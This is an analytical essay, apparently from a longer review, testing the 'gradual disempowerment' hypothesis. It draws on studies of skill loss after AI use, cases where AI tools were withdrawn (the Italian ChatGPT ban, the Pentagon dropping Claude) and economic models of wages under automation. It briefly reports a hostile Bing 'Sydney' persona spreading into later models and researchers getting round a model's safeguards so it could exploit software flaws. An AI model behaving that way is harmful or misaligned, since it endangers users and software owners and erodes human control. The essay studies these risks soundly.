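*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people work alone after using AI, which transcripts cannot show, in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a chatbot that already had the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Those who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

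The paper acknowledges a flaw in its first experiment, which excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, since they might not know how to handle fractions. But people in the AI group who could not handle fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. This could explain the whole result. If everyone excluded had solved none of the final problems, including them would bring both groups' scores to about 55%.

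The second experiment repeated the test with 667 people and fixed the problem by checking everyone's ability before the chatbot appeared. The exclusion rates were nearly equal. The gap shrank to 6 points, with 71% solved after AI help and 77% without it, but was still larger than chance would easily produce. Chance could easily have produced the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%. A third experiment gave reading questions to 201 people, using practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. Those who had used AI got 76% right afterward, against 89% for the others, and skipped 8% of questions against 1%. The second and third experiments, which were sounder than the first, support a real but modest effect on performance. The evidence that people also give up sooner is more mixed.

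How people used the chatbot seemed to matter, though they chose for themselves how to use it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The 12% who reported not using the chatbot at all did best, at 89%. They did better than the comparison group, which had no AI either, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Those who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated.

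It is not clear that anyone lost a skill, since adults do not forget fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI had just practiced on 11 problems, while many of those with it had practiced on none. Among AI users who had asked for answers, scores fell by 11 points from the initial check to the final test, while the comparison group's score hardly moved. Because the final problems were harder, missing practice could explain the whole pattern. If so, an afternoon of practice would undo the harm. Missing practice throughout school would be more serious, since pupils who never master fractions will struggle to learn algebra.

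Liu and colleagues suggest how a small effect could grow. When an AI finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect such tasks to take less time. Working alone then feels slower and harder, which makes them more likely to use AI the next time and shift their expectations further. That would be path dependence within one person. But the experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterward, so they cannot show whether the effect builds up with daily use or is gone by the next morning. The participants also earned the same whether they solved the problems or skipped them, so they had much less reason to persist than an accountant whose AI fails the day before a tax deadline.

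### Doctors who had worked with AI

The best-known evidence from actual work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots live on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed in examinations without it.

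*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland and compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. In unassisted examinations, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (795 examinations) and 22.4% after (648 examinations), a drop of 6 patients per 100. A patient whose adenoma is missed may develop cancer before the next examination, even though doctors can regain the habit of looking carefully.

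Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected only a small effect in people with so much experience. They took the drop as a sign of a real change in behavior. They were also surprised that the drop was larger at centers with higher initial detection rates. Regression to the mean could explain that pattern, since a center with an unusually high detection rate over three months is likely to have a lower one in the next three, with or without AI.

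Doctors were not randomly assigned to AI exposure, so other changes between the two periods could also explain the fall. The review mentions the season and the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The second figure must include colonoscopies done with AI.

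A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse than at the start.

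The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times what they had been, with a plausible range from 0.53 to 0.89. The closest Norwegian figure for experienced doctors is 0.93, with a range from 0.76 to 1.12. A small loss of skill would fit both studies, since ratios between 0.76 and 0.89 fall within both ranges. The studies also counted different things, since the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimeters, which are presumably the easiest to overlook.

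The Norwegian trial also lacked a randomized comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Individual results changed widely, with one experienced doctor's rate falling from 36.1% to 28.5% and another's rising from 14.3% to 27.7%. With so few doctors, a few changes that large could create or hide an average change of several points. The software also did not improve the experienced doctors' results while they had it, which may mean that they never relied on it much and so had little to lose when it was removed.

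Colonoscopy software also does only a small part of the job. It marks spots on the screen, while the doctor steers the camera, judges what the image shows and removes the growth. A study that found no effect from a tool like this would not rule one out for an AI that makes the diagnosis, and a study that did find an effect might understate how large it would be with such an AI.

### What employees report about themselves

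Surveys can cover workplaces that have no performance measure comparable to polyp counts, but they provide weaker evidence. A 2026 survey included 299 employees in technology, finance, professional services, health care, education and the public sector, all at UK organizations that had formally introduced AI tools. Most said they felt confident in the AI's output after a brief review. Other questions covered deferring to the AI and having difficulty doing tasks alone. Daily AI users reported the strongest patterns on all four questions.

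The survey's author cautiously reads the answers as possible signs of "cognitive dependency". The employees described themselves at a single point in time, and nobody tested whether they had become worse at working alone. Each respondent decided what counted as a brief review, and a brief review is enough for many tasks. The link with daily use is also ambiguous, because employees who already find a task hard have more reason to use AI for it every day. The survey is useful mainly for suggesting what to test next.

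The evidence supports the premise, with qualifications. Severe dependence appears to be rare among Claude's users, and the measured losses of skill are small, disputed or brief. But no study has followed people through years of heavy use, and the largest study was least able to detect dependence in the work people now delegate most, such as programming. To learn whether offices could still function without AI, a researcher would have to look at cases where it failed or disappeared.

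### From individuals to societies

All of these studies observe individuals, but the gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns institutions. Sharma and colleagues distinguish situational disempowerment, which concerns how well people see, judge and act within the options they have, from structural disempowerment, which reduces those options. They note that structural disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. A translator who loses all her clients to AI may understand exactly what has happened and respond fully in line with her values. She would count as situationally empowered but have less influence over the economy than before. If this happened to nearly everyone, a survey of conversations could still show low rates of situational disempowerment throughout.

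*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and observes that people can have it at some levels and lack it at others. A person can lose control over a minor goal but keep it over the larger goal it serves. A minister who can no longer draft a letter unaided may still decide what the ministry does. Another minister may write every letter by hand but choose only among policies that an AI has drawn up. The first would look more dependent in any of the studies above, although the second has given up more of the control that matters for the hypothesis.

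Sharma and colleagues propose that competition between unaided people and people working with AI connects the levels. Suppose two firms write planning reports for towns. Staff at one write four reports a month themselves, while staff at the other edit AI drafts and finish twenty. The second firm's reports are accurate and cheaper, but they give slightly more weight to traffic flow, and slightly less to parks, than the staff would have if they had thought it through. The towns cannot see this difference and hire the cheaper firm. After some years, most planning reports in the region have this same slant, though nobody chose it and a person signed every report. No one at the second firm needs to be severely dependent on AI. A mild distortion would be enough if it pointed in the same direction across many reports and competition rewarded the firms that had it.

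Some evidence supports the first part of this story. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people's writing leaned toward the opinions of the language model that helped them write. Other experiments they cite found that writing with AI makes different people's work more alike. Neither result shows that firms working this way drive out other firms, or that the shift persists once clients notice it.

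The Claude data fit the story less well. Anthropic found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in only about 1% of those about business and finance and 3% of those about law and government. This potential was thus most common in conversations about private life, whereas the proposed bridge depends on paid and public work. The conversations also came from consumer accounts, so those about government were presumably mostly with citizens, not officials drafting policy. To test the bridge, researchers would need to compare what teams produce with and without AI, and ask the people involved which version better reflects what they wanted.

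## What happens when the AI is taken away

The second step of the argument is that people can still reverse their dependence on AI. People rarely give up a useful tool just to find out how they would manage without it, so most of the evidence comes from cases where a regulator, supplier or government withdrew the tool, or where it broke down.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that its maker, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train it. The block lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI had responded to the authority's concerns. ChatGPT was only four months old, but some Italian programmers complained that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine.

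*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined whether the programmers' work suffered. It used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. The main result was that Italian output, measured by releases (finished versions of a program that other people can download), fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Only about 2.4% of the users published a release on a given day, and the ban lowered that figure by 1.2 percentage points. The estimate was so imprecise that the true fall could have been anywhere from about a tenth to nine tenths. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

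A year later the economists replaced this paper with a larger one and dropped its headline finding. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users and found no significant overall fall in the amount or quality of their work during the first four working days without ChatGPT. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing reported bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been costing these less experienced programmers time by giving them faulty answers they could not recognize, or it may have distracted them.

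Many Italian programmers probably kept using AI during the ban, so their unchanged output does not show that they managed well without it. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which let a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. Output could have stayed the same because programmers did the work themselves, switched to another AI system or reached ChatGPT through a VPN. *Beyond Code* (2025) adds that a few days are too short to show the effects on software projects, which go through long cycles of design, coding and testing.

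### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been available in ChatGPT for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from regular use in ChatGPT in February 2026.

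GPT-5 took over at once, so these users still had access to AI, but they lost a particular conversational manner and, in some cases, working routines they had built around it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest and found that 27% expressed some attachment to the model, for example as a companion. About 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. One user called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) reported crying all morning. All of these people chose to comment, so the figures do not measure how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

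Researchers interpret the protest differently. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that users were grieving the loss of an attachment rather than making a considered judgment that the new model was less capable. The study of the posts gives more weight to practical complaints. Some users had put a lot of effort into adapting their work to GPT-4o, and paying customers in particular objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of tools. Both accounts could be right about different users.

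The protesters' demands matter more for the question of reversibility. They asked for the old model back, or for the right to choose between models. Few people who miss one chatbot and are offered another will try to manage with none, so the episode shows little about whether they could have. It does show that users had limited power over OpenAI, since their protest succeeded in August but did not prevent the retirement in February. OpenAI has also never provided a fixed, dated copy of the later version of GPT-4o, so users who wanted that version had nowhere else to get it.

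### Interruptions of hours, days and weeks

In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and many other services unavailable for several hours. For most office work, an interruption this short is a poor test of dependence, because someone who wants help with a report can do another task until the service returns. The failure does show that a second AI supplier may not work as a backup, since two companies that rely on the same network can go down together.

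*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries and interviews to study knowledge workers who went without large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, for four days. It points out that most research observes people while they have AI, and that some forms of dependence become visible only when they suddenly lose it. The study comes closer to withdrawing AI itself than the Italian ban or the loss of GPT-4o did. But people who know they will have their tools back by the end of the week can postpone the hardest tasks, and their employers have no reason to reorganize anything.

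A longer interruption began on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both for all customers. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (AP, 2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them. Fable 5 came back after about 18 days, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organizations that the government had approved. A government could still get a leading AI system switched off almost immediately. This was easier because Anthropic had released the models only days earlier, and hardly anyone could have come to depend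 on them.

### The US government replaces Claude

Parts of the US military had used Claude for longer and built more on it. Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Staff used it to search large datasets and write software. The technology company Palantir used Claude's coding tool to build parts of Maven, a platform for analyzing intelligence and selecting targets.

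The relationship broke down because Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but, as PBS reported, gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3. A district court ruled against the government in August (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026), and an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon a month later (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

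Civilian agencies mostly replaced Claude quickly. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had used it for coding, and a spokesman told FedScoop that moving them to tools from OpenAI and Google "has proceeded easily". The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to use ChatGPT or Google's Gemini instead, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026).

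The State Department also switched quickly but accepted an older model. Nextgov/FCW (2026) obtained an internal document showing that the department's chatbot, StateChat, had run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and would now run on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. For a diplomat asking about recent events, that could matter more than any difference in how well the two models write. Employees who had built their own tools on Claude had until March 6, one week after the president's order, to move them.

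Parts of the government then reversed course. On March 26 a court paused the president's order, and the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, restored Anthropic to its earlier status (GSA, 2026). FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and that the Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" it. The president's order interrupted these agencies' use of Claude only briefly, if at all.

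The Pentagon had more to replace and expected more trouble. In March, Air Force Times (2026) reported that some staff thought Claude was better than the alternatives and were delaying the switch. Some were still using it to build automated workflows, and developers were frustrated at losing agents they had built to sift through data. The technology chief of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. Palantir had to put another model into Maven and rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, said that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. He called the cost substantial but gave no figure.

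The phase-out ran slightly past its six-month deadline but took about half the time Saunders had thought a single certification might need. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters on September 10 that the military had moved about 90% of its classified AI work and had finished with Maven "months ago". Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that he expected to complete the rest by the end of the month. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

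The military's loss is harder to assess. In March, a contractor called Claude the best model and complained that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, gave inconsistent answers. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael was defending his own department's decision, while the contractor was complaining about one that made extra work. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That official attributed the difference to features the government platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison does not measure the effect of losing Claude.

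The replacement also had gaps. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly used an earlier Mythos model despite the designation. In *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access to its successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. If the agency had no equal substitute, it may have lost more than the offices that used Claude to write ordinary code did.

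### Leaving a supplier and leaving AI

The Pentagon stopped using Claude but kept using AI. Michael described its earlier reliance on a single model as a mistake and wanted several, because the leading company can change from month to month. Using several suppliers is sensible protection against one that falls behind, raises its prices or refuses certain uses, but it does not make the Pentagon better able to work without AI. It may even make that harder, since an organization with three AI suppliers has less reason to pay for people who can do the work by hand.

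In the earlier example of the 100 firms, a firm that replaces one AI system with another still runs an AI-led process. The switch changes neither the number of firms that have left AI-led work nor the cost of being the first to leave. A country could change AI suppliers every year and never test whether it could go back to human-led work.

In the Pentagon case, the closest thing to such a return came in March, when an official told Air Force Times that staff were doing some tasks manually in programs such as Microsoft Excel, including searches of large datasets that Claude had previously handled. Claude had replaced this way of working at most a few years earlier. The official called the change wasteful but did not describe a breakdown. This is evidence that people could still do some of the work, but it covers only those tasks, and the rest of the system was already moving to other models.

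Switching suppliers is still somewhat relevant to gradual disempowerment, because an AI company that made itself impossible to replace would have a great deal of power over the governments that relied on it. The Pentagon case is evidence against that danger, at least while several companies offer similar models. Officials there also carried out an unpopular order to remove a tool their own staff valued, and did so faster than one experienced contractor had thought likely. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count this as an institution adapting under pressure.

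But the hypothesis concerns AI in general, not any one company. If every supplier's model has the same effect on the size and skills of a ministry's staff, being able to choose between suppliers does not protect against a loss of human influence. Leaving a supplier is common and fairly well documented, but giving up AI altogether has hardly been tried. The closest evidence is probably a few manual searches and four-day trials.

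### Why a short withdrawal can mislead

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications a day and employs 100 officers, who can each decide 10. It introduces an AI system to make the decisions. In the first year all 100 officers are still there and remember the rules. If the system fails for three days, they decide the applications themselves and nobody has to wait.

Ten years later, the office has only 10 people who can decide an application unaided. A three-day AI failure now leaves 2,700 applications undecided. When the system comes back, it clears them within hours, and the office reports a short disruption followed by a full recovery. The recovery looks almost as good as it did in the first year, but it depended entirely on the AI coming back.

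Now suppose the system never comes back. If each experienced officer can train one newcomer a year without falling behind on their own cases, the office will have 20 officers after one year, 40 after two, 80 after three, and enough by the end of the fourth. With 250 working days a year, about 625,000 applications will have piled up by then, which is two and a half years' worth. If the last 10 experienced officers had retired before the failure, the office would have no one to start the training. It could borrow teachers from a neighboring office, but not if every office had made the same change.

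These numbers are invented, and the assumption about training is crude. Officers might learn faster from manuals and old case files, or a government might simplify the rules so that each case took less time. The example shows only that the speed of recovery from a short outage can stay about the same while the ability to recover from a long one disappears. In every real case above, people had used the AI for a few years at most before losing it. Most had learned their work before they had the AI and still remembered how to do it.

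### What would count as a fair test

A fair test would remove every AI system that does the work, including those that contractors use on the organization's behalf. Otherwise the organization may just shift its dependence elsewhere, as Italian programmers could do with Copilot. The withdrawal would also have to last long enough that people could not postpone the work until the AI returned. That might be a month for an office that answers letters, but it would have to be a full year for one that plans a yearly budget.

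Who is tested matters as much as how long the AI is removed. Researchers cannot wait a generation, but they could compare workers who have never done the job without AI with colleagues who learned it before AI arrived. If the newcomers do much worse, the older group's success is weak evidence of how the organization would manage once that group has retired. Newcomers also have less experience overall, so a better design would compare people with equal years in the job, some trained with AI and some without. If researchers chose at random which offices lost AI first, they could also rule out other explanations, such as a busy season.

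Researchers would then measure how much work people completed while the AI was gone, how good that work was and whether it improved with practice. They would learn much less from how quickly things returned to normal once the AI came back, as the benefits office shows. The experiments on fraction problems measured performance without AI, but too briefly for anyone to relearn anything. A month-long test could distinguish people who are out of practice from people who never acquired the skill.

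For some work, such a test would be dangerous. If a hospital lost its diagnostic software for months, its doctors could miss diagnoses and patients could be harmed. Researchers could instead give a separate team real cases from the previous year, withhold the AI and compare the team's decisions with what happened. This would be safer but less realistic, since the team would not face a growing backlog or angry applicants.

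If workers trained entirely with AI regained most of the old performance within a few months of losing the AI, the premise that dependence is reversible would be much better supported than it is now. If they could recover only by getting the AI back, the organization would be close to lock-in even though it had never had a serious failure. Neither result would transfer directly to a whole society. A single office under test can still hire a retired expert or ask another office for help, so it can recover more easily than a whole society could. But it also has to deal with courts, suppliers and other offices that still use AI and expect replies at the same speed, a difficulty that would partly disappear if everyone stopped at once.

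## Human competition as a limit on dependence

An office that permanently loses its AI system can recover only if people can take over its work. The third step of the argument is that people can still compete with AI for most jobs, which also gives them bargaining power over the institutions that need them. As a result, institutions tend to serve people, which Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. Their hypothesis is largely a prediction about what happens when this tendency weakens.

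### Why institutions need people

A person in a rich city can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas helped supply it, mostly to earn a living. Employers pay workers because they need them. Workers spend that pay on things they want, which gives firms a reason to produce those things. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product. If employers stopped needing workers, firms would have less reason to grow coffee for people, even if nobody had decided to stop serving them.

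States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states toward more inclusive institutions. A government has a reason to build schools if it wants a skilled workforce, and to extend political rights to its soldiers' families if it wants a motivated army. Dictators depend less on public approval, but they still need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd.

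Cultures need people to pass them on. A useful recipe or craft spreads because it helps those who learn it, while a belief that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. This protection is weak, and many harmful ideologies have lasted for generations. It would be weaker still if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies, though the harm was small and people did most of the spreading.

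Kulveit and colleagues argue that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to recognize "because we have never seen its absence". That makes the claim hard to test, but history shows that being needed can give people very little protection. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers and denied them almost everything. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to provide what others need. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that systems that relied on people left them some influence, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

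Some people also live well without being needed. Rich democracies pay pensions to millions who will never work again. But pensioners vote, own property and have working relatives who expect pensions of their own, so their position does not show how a government would treat a whole population whose work had lost its value.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

A population in that position need not be poor. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases where people keep or increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. In the economy, people might live on dividends or a basic income while AI systems made more of the decisions about what to build. In politics, citizens might enjoy low crime and efficient services and still vote, but their votes would change little. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural case to that of Indigenous peoples in North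 America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and wider audiences than before, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by the usual measures. AI-run firms might outbid people for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing. Firms might also stop maintaining supply chains that serve only people, because human customers account for too little of their revenue.

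Relative disempowerment is harder to notice than absolute disempowerment, since incomes and public services could improve throughout. People also disagree about how bad it would be. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living fell, because humanity could no longer direct its resources toward ends it chose. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and safety might accept it. Accepting it would be risky if people without influence could not stop relative disempowerment from becoming absolute.

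### Evidence from oil states

The nearest historical test is what political scientists call rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from outside the domestic economy, usually from oil. Such a government needs little tax revenue, so it has less reason to bargain with taxpayers. It can also use the money to keep the army and the leading families loyal. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as an example of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens, and expect tax revenue from AI companies to have a similar effect.

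Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But countries differ in many ways besides oil, and some oil producers were autocracies before anyone drilled there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. In 2011 they reported that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the pattern had changed around 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. After governments nationalized the industry and received the money themselves, oil seemed to make a transition to democracy less likely.

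If Andersen and Ross are right, the history supports the mechanism fairly well, because the effect appeared when oil income began to reach the state. The history also suggests a limit, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil seems to have done more to keep autocracies in place than to bring democracies down, but in most rich countries the disempowerment hypothesis depends on the second effect.

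Oil states are also an imperfect comparison because oil can replace taxes but not the loyal people who guard palaces and run ministries. AI might eventually reduce the need for those people too. In the smaller Gulf monarchies, foreign workers do most of the work and have few political rights, while many citizens live comfortably with little say in government. The workers' position suggests that a group can be indispensable but still weak if employers can easily replace any one member. The citizens' position is close to relative disempowerment, although their rulers are human and share a language, a religion and often family ties with them.

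### How wages can rise before they collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes wages rising and then collapsing as AI spreads, rather than falling steadily as people become less necessary. This path comes from an economic model by Korinek and Suh (2024). In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, they ask what would happen to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can do.

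The economic model divides all work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine would need to do them. In it, machines take over the simplest tasks first and move on to more complex ones as technology improves. Machines do the automated tasks as well as people, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs every kind of task, and doing more of one makes up only poorly for doing less of another.

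Automation raises wages by increasing output, because plentiful machines take over some of the work of scarce workers. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages by making an additional worker less valuable. With a fixed stock of machines, the first effect is stronger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels, so wages rise and then fall. They stop falling once labor is no longer scarcer than machines, and from then on they equal the cost of renting a machine.

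An extreme version of the model shows how sudden the change could be. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. An economy has one worker and nine machines, all equally productive at automated tasks, and it needs all tasks in fixed proportions. With nothing automated, the worker does everything and produces 1 unit. Once machines do half the tasks, the worker can spend the whole day on the other half and get through twice as much, so output doubles. The machines easily keep up, and since some stand idle, nobody pays to use one. The worker therefore receives the entire output. Up to 90% automation,

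wage = output = 1 / (1 − share of tasks automated)

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labor's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 80% | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 89.9% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 100% |
| 95% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

At 90%, all nine machines are in use. Beyond that point, the tasks that only a person can do no longer fill the worker's day, so the worker spends part of it on the same tasks as the machines. The economy now has ten interchangeable producers that together make 10 units, and each earns 1. The wage has dropped by nine tenths, although output has not fallen and the worker still has a job.

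An economist watching this economy would have seen only improvement until shortly before the collapse, and would have found no warning in labor's share. After the collapse, the wage is back at 1, where it started, so the worker can buy as much as before automation but receives only a tenth of what the economy produces. That resembles relative disempowerment. If competition from machines had meanwhile driven up the price of land or energy, the same wage might no longer cover rent and heating.

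The drop is so abrupt because the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions. Korinek and Suh give a less rigid example with one unit of labor and ten of capital (machines and other equipment). Wages in that example start to fall at about 83% automation and are down about 85% by the time automation reaches 91%. In another of their examples, labor and capital are equally plentiful and one task substitutes more easily for another. By their formula, the wage then rises by less than half and gradually returns to its starting level. A long boom followed by a crash is therefore one of several possible paths.

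The number of machines also matters. In the illustration, a tenth machine would move the turning point from 90% to about 91%, and ten more would move it to 95%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which eventually pulls wages down, and capital accumulation, which pushes them up. Korinek (2024) explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that wages can fall even without full automation if automation moves quickly enough. If machines can do every task, adding more of them will not keep wages up.

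Korinek and Suh simulate this race in four scenarios:

- Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely.
- Machines take over everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete.
- Machines take over everything within 5 years, and wages collapse after about 3.
- Machines take over a large share of tasks quickly, but some tasks remain out of reach. Wages collapse early and begin to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

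The fourth scenario shows that wages can collapse without lock-in. Avoiding lock-in does require people to get through several years of very low wages with their property and political rights intact. In a more pessimistic version, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, so the stock of machines cannot keep growing as fast. Even with slow automation, wages then peak after about 10 years, and labor loses its scarcity after 25. These dates come from illustrative parameters, so they show possible paths but don't indicate which is likely.

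### Jobs and pay in 2026

On a path like this, total employment would reveal little in the early years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job losses from AI in the payroll records of several million American workers. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

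Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

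Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education level, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reviewed an earlier version of the study and considered the AI explanation flawed. Later data resolve some of the doubt, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. They still cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes.

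France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. So a young person could find it harder to get a first permanent job, while people who already had one were more likely to stay in it.

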